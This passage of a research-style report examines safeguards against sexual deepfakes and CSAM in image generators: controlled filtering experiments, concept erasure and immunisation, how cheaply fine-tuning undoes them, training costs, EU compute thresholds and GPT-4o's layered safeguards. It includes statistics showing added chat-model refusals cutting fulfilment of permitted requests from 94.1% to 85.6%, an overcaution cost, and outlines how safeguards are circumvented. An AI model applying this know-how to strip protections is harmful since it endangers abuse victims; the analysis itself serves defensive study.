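Stability AI paid for a new training run, received complaints within days and saw few people build on the result, even for harmless purposes. The filter might have benefited potential victims, but they were not the company's customers and mostly did not know about it. When SDXL won users back, sexual derivatives returned too. A company that considered only these outcomes would conclude that it should filter lightly, if at all.

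Filtering did help the company's reputation somewhat. When the Stanford audit found suspected CSAM in LAION-5B, Stability AI could reply that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion. But this benefit came a year after the company lost users, and only because a scandal prompted questions. If all developers had to filter, no company would lose users to a less careful competitor, although the older models would remain in circulation.

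Openness about safeguards has a similar drawback. Stability AI published the exact threshold for version 2.0, so users knew what to complain about. It published no such details for SDXL, so outsiders had to guess. Most developers of video generators have not published such details either. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and found that only one, for Nvidia's Cosmos, described its safeguards against sexual misuse in any detail. They wrote to all ten developers for more information and received one brief reply.

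## Controlled tests of training-data filtering, 2025–2026

For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues tested filtering by training the same model several times and changing only the pictures. Each run took about 120 processor-hours. The effect of filtering is harder to isolate in Stable Diffusion 2.0 because its text encoder also changed.

### Training one model on cleaner and dirtier data

In one test, researchers collected 7.94 million pictures made by earlier image generators. An automatic judge, LlavaGuard, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers then trained four models with 1.2 billion weights, each on a different version of the collection: one without the flagged pictures, one unchanged, and two with extra copies of the flagged pictures, which raised their share to 5% and 9.6%. Everything else stayed the same, including the random seed. Each model made 10,000 pictures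 from the same prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were likely to draw out unsafe pictures.

| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Someone who typed only harmless prompts would have noticed no difference between these models. With adversarial prompts, cleaner data clearly helped, but the benefit was uneven. Friedrich and colleagues summarise it with a curve, where p is the unsafe percentage of the training data and q the unsafe percentage of the outputs:

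q = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

At p = 5 the fraction is 0.84, which gives 25.5%, as measured. At p = 1.2 it is exactly one half, so a collection with 1.2% unsafe pictures has about half the maximum effect. The curve is slightly too high there, at 21.9% against a measured 20.6%. Most of the benefit of filtering therefore comes from removing the last percentage point or two, and a careless filter that reduces the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% achieves almost nothing.

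The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of 1 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When they shrank the collection to 1 million but kept the share at 1.2%, the result was 21.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the original 20.6%. However, all the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model with a smaller collection saw each picture more often. To check whether this repetition mattered, the team trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe pictures and then doubled its training time. It had then seen twice as many unsafe pictures, counting repeats, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. That was a single run, but it suggests that a filter with a given miss rate works about as well on a large collection as on a small one.

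The filtered model showed no loss of quality on three automatic measures. On FID, for example, where lower is better, it scored 28.1 and the unfiltered model scored 27.9. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of their collection, however, and the much stricter filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 harmed that model's pictures of people. A score averaged over 30,000 everyday captions may also hide a loss of quality in one subject.

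### What the 16.6% measures

The filtered model's figure of one unsafe picture in six covers all nine of LlavaGuard's categories, which include weapons, animal cruelty and disasters as well as pornography. Nine tenths of the prompts were adversarial. The percentages below are shares of all 10,000 outputs.

| What the judge flagged | 0% unsafe data | 1.2% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and other sexual content | 5.1% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
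| Violence | 5.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Weapons and drugs | 2.9% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| The five other categories together | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.6% |

Filtering reduced sexual content and nudity more than other unsafe content. Removing the 1.2% of training pictures that were unsafe cut sexual content and nudity by a third, from 7.7% to 5.1%, and other unsafe content by only about a ninth. Sexual content and nudity made up less than a third of the 16.6% that remained. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on nudity to draw it well, whereas humiliation or hatred depends more on the context of a scene.

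Even the 5.1% does not measure the ability to produce NCII, because the judge counts nudes of invented adults. NCII must show a recognisable real person, and nobody tested for likeness. Friedrich and colleagues say they did not train or test on illegal material, and legally could not.

The exact figure also depends on the automatic judge and the random seed used in training. When three other judges scored the same pictures, the four rates for the filtered model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all four judges gave it the lowest rate of the full-size models. Retraining it with different random seeds produced average rates from 14.5% to 19.3%. The reduction from filtering is more certain than the exact rate. Over five training runs each, the filtered models averaged 17.7% and the unfiltered models 21.8%.

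Similar caution applies to the team's finding that the share of unsafe outputs rose by about 6 percentage points a year across 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers may be filtering out sexual pictures and leaving other unsafe ones. (Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which releases open-weight models.) Newer models also follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so adversarial prompts are more likely to produce the images they describe. The trend is therefore poor evidence that developers have become more careless.

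### How permitted concepts combine into a prohibited one

The filtered model was trained without any pictures that LlavaGuard rated unsafe, but it still produced unsafe pictures. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed some, the team kept only pictures that all four judges rated safe. This removed another 14.7% of the collection, but the rate of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%. The artificial training pictures did not explain the result either, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs and other real pictures from the web did worse, at 23.1%. Changing the text encoder had a larger effect, with a rate of 9.6% for SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had trained to lose unsafe meanings.

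The remaining explanation is that the model assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts. The word "red" appears in captions for cars, coats and bicycles, and the network lowers its loss by learning something about red that applies to all of them. It can then apply red to an object that appeared only in blue in its training data. GLIDE could draw a hedgehog using a calculator by combining concepts in this way. A model trained on harmless pictures of ketchup, kitchen knives and people asleep on the floor has most of what it needs to draw a murder scene.

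Whether the filtered model combines the parts into an unsafe picture partly depends on chance. The team gave it 256 prompts and generated 16 pictures from each. For 57% of the prompts no picture was unsafe, for 2% every picture was, and for the rest some were. A user who retries a prompt is therefore more likely to get an unsafe picture than the average rate per picture suggests.

Developers therefore have to remove at least one of the concepts that make up a prohibited picture, as well as every example of the picture itself. For CSAM, as Thiel argued after his audit of LAION-5B, that means leaving out either sexual material or children.

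### A test of removing children

Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of collections that contain adult sexual material, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving out children stops a model from generating such material. They could not lawfully or ethically produce CSAM, so they tested whether a model trained without pictures of children could still draw a child wearing glasses. Glasses were a harmless substitute for the sexual content, chosen because they also change how a person looks.

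The first difficulty was identifying pictures of children. Of more than 20 automatic methods, the best found 94% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 35% of those without. On a collection of 34 million pictures of faces, the same method took nine days on eight A100 processors and found only 87% of the pictures with children, leaving about 519,000 in the collection.

Creţu and colleagues then trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the first Stable Diffusion's denoising network from scratch and paid people to judge the pictures. They measured protection by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

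1 − (1 − r)^n

and they looked for the smallest n that makes this at least 95%. If half of all attempts succeed, a user needs 5. If a fifth succeed, the user needs 14. For small r the answer is close to 3 / r, so a filter has to reduce the success rate to about 3 in 1,000 before the user needs a thousand attempts.

The filtered models needed at most 12 pictures, which take only minutes to generate on a home computer with a graphics card. Filtering did make the task harder, and raters judged the children in the resulting pictures to be about seven years older, but fine-tuning then removed nearly all of the added difficulty. Filtering made no measurable difference when the team adapted the models to depict a particular child, which is the situation most relevant to a school.

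Better detection would not solve this for open-weight models. The team simulated a perfect filter by choosing a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. None of their prompts produced the character before fine-tuning, but afterward the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering pictures of children out of training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. They also expect filtering to work less well on the huge collections that companies use, because more pictures of children would slip through. In their tests, a user needed 12 attempts with the smaller collection and 9 with the larger. But pictures of children also made up a greater share of the larger collection after filtering, at about 2.1% compared with 0.6% of the smaller one, as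 calculated from their figures. The result therefore fits Friedrich and colleagues' finding that the share of such pictures matters, not the number.

Creţu and colleagues' conclusion about open-weight models also concerns removing one concept while keeping the other. Their training data still contained many images of people wearing glasses, just as an ordinary web collection contains many images with nudity. They did not test removing both concepts. If a developer removed both children and sexual material, a user would have to restore both.

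For closed models, filtering may be worth more in combination with other safeguards than alone, because a filter that makes people try more often can help a developer catch them. As an invented example, suppose that a service's checks detect 30% of prohibited attempts. A user who needs 3 attempts has a 66% chance of triggering at least one alert, and one who needs 12 has a 99% chance. However, a user can spread attempts over several accounts, as Creţu and colleagues warn.

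### Choosing what to remove

| Removed from the training data | Protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images only | Little, since the model can still combine concepts | Almost none |
| Pictures of children | Some against CSAM, none for adult victims | Worse pictures of related subjects |
| Sexual pictures | Some against both CSAM and NCII | Loss of many harmless pictures of people |
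| All pictures of people | The most, as with GLIDE (filtered) | A model that few people want |

Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit", but the filtering had side effects. One filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures contained children and had been removed. Filtered models also drew mothers as older, and one tended to turn photographs of women into paintings. A general quality score did not reflect most of these problems, which is a reason to be careful with the reassuring scores in *No Safe Dose*. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of the problems and caused others.

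The choice of what to filter is simpler for NCII. A sexual deepfake combines nudity with a real person's likeness, and the user can supply the likeness from photographs after the model's release, so developers can remove only the sexual content in advance. Filtering also worked best on sexual content in the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues. A developer who can apply only one filter should probably choose sexual content, even though its definition is vaguer.

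### Removing a concept from finished weights

Training a large model again from scratch is expensive, so many researchers try to remove a concept from the finished weights instead. The best-known method of concept erasure, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turns guidance around. Instead of exaggerating the difference that a caption makes, it trains the network to move in the opposite direction whenever the caption c names the prohibited concept:

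new guess = ε(z_t, t, ∅) − η · (ε(z_t, t, c) − ε(z_t, t, ∅))

Here ε is the original network's prediction, ∅ is an empty caption and η sets the strength. If the original network predicts 0.2 without the prohibited caption and 0.3 with it, and η is 1, the new network learns to output 0.1 when given that caption, so the caption now leads away from the concept.

Erasing a concept in this way can damage others that overlap with it. Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* that erasing "nudity" also disturbs "person". They instead use editing software to make a safe version of each unsafe picture, showing the same scene with the person clothed, and train the network to move towards that version.

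Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that erased concepts can also come back by accident when people fine-tune the model for an unrelated purpose. They traced part of the problem to the attention heads, the small units inside the network's attention layers. Some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning, but if erasure has altered them, later fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards their original behaviour. Erasure lasted longer in their tests when they left those heads alone and made the changes elsewhere.

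Harmless fine-tuning can also make a filtered model less safe. Fine-tuning on only about 3,000 attractive, harmless pictures raised the unsafe rate of Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model by 8.7 points to 25.3%, about as high as that of a model trained on 5% unsafe pictures. The rates of the other three full-size models rose by 4.4 to 6.0 points, so the filtered model still had the lowest rate, but by a smaller margin. The fine-tuning probably made the model better at drawing in general, including the unsafe pictures it could already assemble, since harmless pictures can't have taught it what unsafe ones look like.

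### Making fine-tuning fail

Some researchers go further and try to prepare a model so that harmful fine-tuning does not work, which they call immunisation. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training. On harmless pictures, the network trains as usual. On prohibited ones, it tries to minimise

−E‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε‖² + β · L_noise

The first term is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign, so the network learns to predict the noise badly. That alone could leave knowledge in the network that fine-tuning might use to rebuild the concept, so the second term, with strength β, pushes the network's internal signals for these pictures towards random numbers.

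The team tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the standard method had erased Van Gogh's style, fine-tuning restored it within about 100 steps. With GIFT, the style did not return for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to reproduce individual training pictures but could not apply the style to a new subject. For sexual content, the pictures were still noisy or broken after 2,500 steps, while the model could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning on harmless material made this protection stronger, the opposite of what Friedrich and colleagues found with their filtered model.

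Kamachee and colleagues cite this method as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. Abdalla and colleagues show no results for sexual content beyond that point, so the protection might fail soon after it or last much longer. They immunised each model against only one concept, used a few dozen sexual pictures and say that the method does not guarantee full immunity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also give reason to doubt immunisation in general. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, they tested four other methods and found that these lost much of their protection when conditions differed from those their developers had prepared for.

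Results from language models are more encouraging. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical texts out of a language model's training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. The resulting model, with a billion weights, needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical texts as a model trained with filtering alone. It is uncertain whether this would work for image generators. An image generator could probably learn nudity from a small set of pictures, as it can a new character's appearance, whereas medicine consists of many separate facts.

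### What 2,500 steps cost a determined user

According to Creţu and colleagues, existing ways of adapting a model take less than an hour on processors that anyone can rent cheaply. If 2,500 steps take an hour, and renting the processors costs an assumed $2 per hour, a determined user could overcome the protection in an hour for $2. Protection that lasted ten times as long would take ten hours and $20 to overcome. Lack of skill or training pictures is probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

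Creţu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which adds up the whole time a user needs:

time to adapt the model + time per picture × number of attempts

A good defence for a closed model, which users usually cannot adapt, has to require an enormous number of attempts to get past it. For an open-weight model, it has to make adaptation take about as much effort as training from scratch. Stable Diffusion took 150,000 processor-hours to train, so a defence that takes one hour to undo falls far short of that standard.

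Creţu and colleagues consider offenders who already break the law, share costs and are in no hurry. Kamachee and colleagues argue for small obstacles with less determined users in mind, such as teenagers with little technical skill, so both can be right. But filtering deters these users only while ready-made altered versions of the model are hard to find, which depends more on the sites that host them than on the developer.

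Filtering can still help when altered versions exist. Someone who restores a model's ability to make sexual images has to collect suitable pictures and deliberately undo a safeguard, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that laws can target this. It is harder to prove intent against someone who merely downloaded a model that could make such images from the start. Filtering also protects people from those who would misuse the original model but never look for an altered one. Nobody has measured how many such users there are.

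This modest benefit costs a large developer little. Friedrich and colleagues needed about 370 processor-hours to check 7.94 million pictures, or $740 at the same assumed rate. That was three times the computing of one of their training runs, so a small team would notice the expense, but others can reuse the labels. Developers could also report how long their safeguards survive fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten developers of video generators, and none mentioned such a test.

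Even a perfect defence against fine-tuning would not stop a determined user from training a new model. Each of the models in *No Safe Dose* cost about $250 to train, at $2 per processor-hour. They were small and their pictures were unremarkable, but as training a good model gets cheaper, such a user has less reason to break into a protected one.

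## Training an image generator for $1,500

In March 2026 Photoroom, a French company that makes a photo-editing app for online sellers, reported that it had trained an image generator from scratch in 24 hours on 32 of Nvidia's H200 processors (*PRX Part 3*, 2026). It has published the method and the code. The run took 32 × 24 = 768 processor-hours, which would cost $1,536 at $2 per processor-hour.

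The $1,500 figure is for a one-day experiment, not for the model that people can download from Photoroom. *PRX Pixel* calls the experiment a "recipe-validation run" and says that Photoroom trained the released model, which has about 7 billion weights, separately. It gives no price for that training. A cheap run lets engineers see whether a combination of methods works before they spend far more on it. Nvidia provided access to the processors, so the $1,500 may be an estimate at rental prices rather than what Photoroom paid.

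### What Photoroom combined

Nearly all the methods came from other people's papers. Some of them save computing by giving the network fewer patches per picture. Photoroom trained directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, which usually takes more computing, but it offset this by using large patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels then has 16 × 16 = 256 patches, compared with the 1,024 typical for a network that works on compressed pictures. With a method called TREAD, a random half of the patches also skip most of the network's layers and rejoin near the end, so the middle layers process only 128.

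Other methods help the network learn more from each picture. Photoroom's network predicts the clean picture instead of the noise, so the training software can compare the prediction with the original in several ways at once:

L = L_flow + 0.1 · L_LPIPS + 0.01 · L_DINO + 0.5 · L_REPA

L_flow is the standard flow-matching loss. L_LPIPS measures differences in texture and fine detail, and L_DINO measures differences in what the pictures show. Both use image-recognition networks that others had already trained. L_REPA pushes the new network's internal signals towards those of DINOv3, a recognition network from Meta. DINOv3 can already tell a dog from a chair, and the new network learns to do this faster by matching DINOv3's signals than by denoising alone.

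The model processed 102.4 million pictures at 512 by 512 pixels and another 10.2 million at 1,024 by 1,024, counting repeats. That is about a twentieth of what the first Stable Diffusion processed.

Photoroom calls the result clearly usable. It followed prompts well and had a consistent style, but it also produced texture glitches, occasional wrong anatomy and unreliable results on very hard prompts. The company blames these flaws on too little training and too narrow a range of pictures, not on the method. The larger model it released uses the same methods, which somewhat supports this explanation. But Photoroom did not compare the one-day model with anyone else's, so outsiders have to judge it mainly from sample pictures.

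### The cost curve

Earlier runs cost much more. Sehwag and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 200,000 hours on A100 processors, or $300,000 at their price of $1.50 per hour. PixArt-α, a 2023 research model, cost $28,400 to train, and the Sehwag group's own 2024 model cost $1,890.

Before its one-day run, Photoroom had trained a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under ten days, also on 32 H200s (*We're open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it*, 2025). The cheapest run came in November 2026, when Rodrigo González, Olmos and colleagues trained a small model with 206 million weights on one RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers (*Asuka-FM*, 2026). Training took 149 hours, which would cost $49 at the rental price of $0.33 per hour.

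| Model | Computing for the final run | Price | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 200,000 hours, A100 | $300,000 | 0.50 |
| PixArt-α (2023) | 18,000 hours, A100 | $28,400 | 0.48 |
| Sony AI's model (2024) | 500 hours, H100 | $1,890 | 0.46 |
| Photoroom's ten-day model (2025) | Under 7,700 hours, H200 | Under $15,400 | None given |
| Photoroom's one-day run (2026) | 768 hours, H200 | $1,536 | None given |
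| i1 (2026) | 45,000 hours, TPU v5p | $90,000, at an assumed $2 per hour | 0.84 |
| Asuka-FM (2026) | 149 hours, RTX 4090 | $49 | 0.61 |

The drop from $1,890 to $1,536 came from a lower price per processor-hour, not better methods. Sehwag and colleagues assumed $3.75 per processor-hour, and at Photoroom's rate of $2 their run would have cost about $1,000. Photoroom used about 50% more processor-hours, though it trained at a higher resolution.

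i1, the fully open model from Princeton, doesn't fit the downward trend either. Zeng and colleagues report 708 hours on a machine with 64 of Google's TPU processors. Models closer to the top cost more still. According to *SeFi-Image* (2026), the open-weight model Z-Image took 314,000 hours on H800 processors, or about $630,000 at $2 per hour, while SeFi-Image itself took 125,000 hours on the slower A800. A passable image generator has therefore become roughly a hundred times cheaper since 2022, but a developer that wants to come near the best open-weight models still needs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

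GenEval overstates the quality of the cheap models. The $49 model scored higher on it than DALL-E 2, which got 0.52, but Zeng and colleagues warn that GenEval scores may not match human judgement. On the test with detailed prompts, the $49 model scored 78.5 and i1 scored 86.7.

Cheap training matters more to a small group that wants to release its own model without safeguards than to a person who wants abusive pictures, because that person can alter an existing model for a few dollars. The Stable Diffusion users who planned in 2022 to raise money for such a model would have needed a sponsor with a large cluster, as Stability AI's partners did. A similar group today could pay for a first attempt itself.

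### Where the savings came from

Sehwag and colleagues got most of their savings by hiding patches of each picture. For most of the training, their network processed only a random quarter of the patches. Hiding patches crudely damages the model, because the hidden patches might contain the object that the caption names. In a small test, hiding 75% of the patches worsened one version of the FID score from 3.79 to 16.5.

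To address this, they first ran all the patches through a small extra network called a "patch-mixer". It spreads information between patches, so those that remain also contain some information from the hidden ones. With the patch-mixer, the score was 5.03. The team ended each stage of training with a short period in which no patches were hidden. For the same amount of computing, hiding patches worked a little better than using a smaller network, with an ordinary FID of 6.96 against 7.09.

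They also reused components that others had already trained. Their autoencoder came from SDXL, so Stability AI had already paid for it. Rodrigo González and colleagues similarly reused the FLUX.2 autoencoder and a small language model to process the prompts. On a home graphics card, compressing the pictures during training would have taken about 60% of the total time, so the team compressed them in advance for the low-resolution stage.

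Training on pictures from older image generators helped too. Sehwag and colleagues trained one model on real pictures only and another on a mixture that was 40% generated. The two scored the same on GenEval and nearly the same on FID. But when GPT-4o compared their pictures on one set of prompts, it picked the mixture-trained model's 63% of the time and the real-only model's 21%.

The saving most directly tied to publication is that followers can skip experiments others have already run. In June 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported that a standard component, which feeds the picture's noise level to every layer, does almost nothing for an image generator. Removing it from one of their test networks cut the weights from 1.25 to 1.02 billion and lowered the score for detailed prompts only from 87.67 to 87.38. By November, Rodrigo González and colleagues had dropped the component from their own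 model and credited Zeng's i1 for the idea. They also adopted i1's practice of giving each picture several captions, which helps when pictures are few, and trained on only 625,000 pictures.

### Costs outside the $1,500

Photoroom's $1,500 covers only the successful run. The company had first tested the methods one by one and written two long posts about the results, and its first release in 2025 had already followed "weeks of experimentation". It hasn't said how much computing this took. i1 used more than 700,000 processor-hours for experiments and about 45,000 for the final run. A single baseline experiment took about 2,000 processor-hours, more than Photoroom's entire one-day run. If Photoroom had the same ratio of experiments to final training, it would have needed about $24,000 of computing before the $1,500 run.

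Staff probably cost more than the processors. Photoroom credits nine people with its 2025 model and four others with earlier work. If five engineers, each paid $3,000 a week, spent six weeks on the experiments, their pay would come to $90,000, nearly sixty times the cost of the training run.

The price also leaves out data preparation. Photoroom trained on three public collections of generated pictures that others had paid to make, at least one of them from the closed service Midjourney, and used captions that it had rewritten. Larger collections also take time to move. According to Photoroom's *building a modern data stack*, exporting tens of millions of pictures for training would have taken about two weeks. Sehwag and colleagues likewise left out the cost of compressing their pictures and processing the captions, reasoning that a developer does this once and reuses the result.

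Someone who copies a published recipe avoids many of these costs. Photoroom's *PRX* code includes the training software, the methods for skipping patches and the quality tests. Photoroom did not release its exact training pictures, but a newcomer can find others, as the replacements for LAION-5B show. Aubin and colleagues provide a small training program with their MONET collection. They say it gives good results, without defining "good", after about a day on one H200, which would cost $48. They think closed data, more than secret techniques, had kept outsiders from competing.

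The follower still gets a worse model than the leading developers have, and must find someone able to fix the run when it breaks.

### The European Union's compute thresholds

Some AI rules apply only to models that were trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of "general-purpose" models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that produces text, images or video normally counts as one if its training took more than 10^23 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Above 10^25, the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk.

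An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. If Photoroom's processors reached 40% of that speed, the one-day run took

768 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 operations

or about 1% of the lower threshold. The true number may be smaller. Sehwag and colleagues counted their operations directly, and their total implies that their processors ran at only about a fifth of full speed. Except for theirs, the figures below assume 40% of each processor's rated speed, or full speed for Asuka-FM.

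| Training run | Estimated operations | Share of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Asuka-FM | Under 10^20 | Under 0.1% |
| Sony AI's model | 3.45 × 10^20 | 0.3% |
| Photoroom's one-day run | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1% |
| Photoroom's ten-day model | Up to 1.1 × 10^22 | Up to 11% |
| i1 | 3 × 10^22 | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 9 × 10^22 | 90% |
| Z-Image | 4.5 × 10^23 | 450% |

Even Stable Diffusion 2.1 is below the threshold. So is the first Stable Diffusion, at about 7 × 10^22, although offenders were still using altered versions of it in 2024. An earlier draft of the guideline set a lower threshold of 10^22, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That would have covered the Stable Diffusion models and probably i1, but not the one-day run.

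The threshold is only a guide. The Commission says a model below it may still count if it is general enough and competent at a wide range of tasks, so an official could argue that a capable image generator qualifies. But this classification would do little to prevent sexual deepfakes, because the ordinary duties are to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. None of them requires a nudity filter, and developers that release a model under a free licence are exempt from most of the documentation. The safety duties start at 10^25 operations, about 9,000 times as many as in Photoroom's one-day run, which would cost some $14 million. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

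Most people who alter a model are also exempt from a developer's duties, which apply only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For a model like Stable Diffusion 2.1, that threshold would be about 67,000 processor-hours, while removing a safeguard may take one processor-hour.

Lowering the threshold a hundredfold would not help much. The developer of a one-day model could stay under it by stopping a few hours early, and renting 32 processors for a day attracts no attention. Regulators would also have to deal with many harmless projects, the cheapest of which are already classroom exercises. *MiniDog* (2026) teaches students to train a generator of dog pictures in about an hour on four older graphics cards. Compute thresholds work better for their original purpose of finding the few developers with the most advanced models, but far less advanced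 models can produce a humiliating picture of a classmate.

### Coding agents and the engineering work

If engineers cost more than processors, cheaper engineering could let more people train image generators than cheaper computing has. Much of the engineering is programming, and AI models now do a lot of that. A coding agent is a language model that writes software, runs it and corrects its own mistakes with little supervision.

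METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling about every 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

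The doubling time is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the horizons depend on how long people took to do the same tasks. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62.

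Even 12 hours would cover many of the jobs in a run like Photoroom's, such as getting published code to work on a rented cluster or finding out why the processors are waiting for data. An agent can check its own work on these jobs by measuring whether the software runs faster.

Other parts of the job need judgement. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like training an image generator, but choosing the training pictures and noticing that hands look wrong are also hard to check automatically. The filtered models that Creţu and colleagues trained had faults that barely showed up in a general quality score, so an agent relying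 on that score would have missed them.

There seems to be no published test in which an agent had to reproduce an image generator's training run. The nearest evidence concerns language models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The company evidently thinks that knowing how the work is done would save its rivals time, even when they have capable agents of their own.

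An agent adds least where the code is already public, as with PRX and i1, because a competent engineer can run it anyway. It adds more where a developer has published a paper without code, or left out the details that made training stable. The DALL-E team's struggle with 16-bit numbers was one such problem, and its solution was easy to check because training either stayed stable or broke down. Keeping such details secret will probably delay rivals less and less. If agents' time horizon kept doubling at the present rate, after a year it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, perhaps as long as Photoroom's early experiments took.

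A coding agent could plan and launch 300 experiments like those behind i1, but someone would still have to pay for 700,000 processor-hours, which cost $1.4 million at $2 each. The companies that sell coding agents cannot easily prevent this use, because a shoe retailer's request for help with training an image generator looks the same as a request from someone who intends to release a model without safeguards.

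## GPT-4o's image generator and its followers: the gap when the recipe is unpublished

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, its chatbot, as part of the language model GPT-4o. OpenAI had published the architecture and training settings of a research version of DALL-E 2, but for the new generator it published a safety document and not the recipe. Rivals could still study the generator's pictures and train on them, so this case tests how long a secret recipe delays rivals when everyone can see the results.

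### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's safety document gives one substantial technical fact, that the generator is autoregressive. Like the first DALL-E, it predicts a picture piece by piece instead of using diffusion. Because the generator is part of GPT-4o, it can also use what the language model has learned. OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its training pictures, the amount of computing or how it turns predicted pieces into a sharp picture.

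Outsiders had to guess the rest of GPT-4o's design. GLM-Image, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in January 2026, uses one design that would fit the description. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, an autoregressive transformer with 9 billion weights first produces about 256 tokens that set the layout, then 1,000 to 4,000 more for finer detail. A diffusion decoder with 7 billion weights turns these into the finished picture. Whether GPT-4o works like this is unknown. The hint may not have mattered much, because Alibaba's Qwen-Image, a strong follower released five months before GLM-Image, was a diffusion model.

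Most of OpenAI's document concerns safeguards. The chat model can refuse a request, classifiers can block the prompt, and further checks examine the finished picture. OpenAI asked outside testers to try to get around the rules, then replayed thousands of their conversations automatically. The classifiers alone kept 95.5% of the results within the rules. Letting the chat model refuse as well raised this to 97.1%, but the system then fulfilled only 85.6% of permitted requests, down from 94.1%. In 364 test conversations about erotic content, about 2% of the results still broke the rules with every safeguard on.

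At launch OpenAI also refused to edit realistic photographs of children. It had set its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. The classifier recognised 97% of the children in a test set, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, usually a young-looking adult.

A rival generator that matches GPT-4o's image quality does not come with these protections, because nearly all of them run on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI has kept this arrangement since. It describes similar checks for ChatGPT Images 2.0, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says that the newer model's protections have the same basis.

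### What GPT-4o could do that open-weight models could not

Earlier image generators garbled words and missed parts of long requests. GPT-4o could put readable text into a picture, follow detailed instructions and edit an uploaded photograph. Editing matters most for abuse because it makes fake pictures of a private person easier to produce. Earlier open-weight models usually had to be adapted to the person's face first, whereas an editing model needs only one photograph. OpenAI warned that without controls its generator could alter photographs "in ways that could be detrimental to the people depicted".

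Votes give a rough measure of how far ahead it was. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

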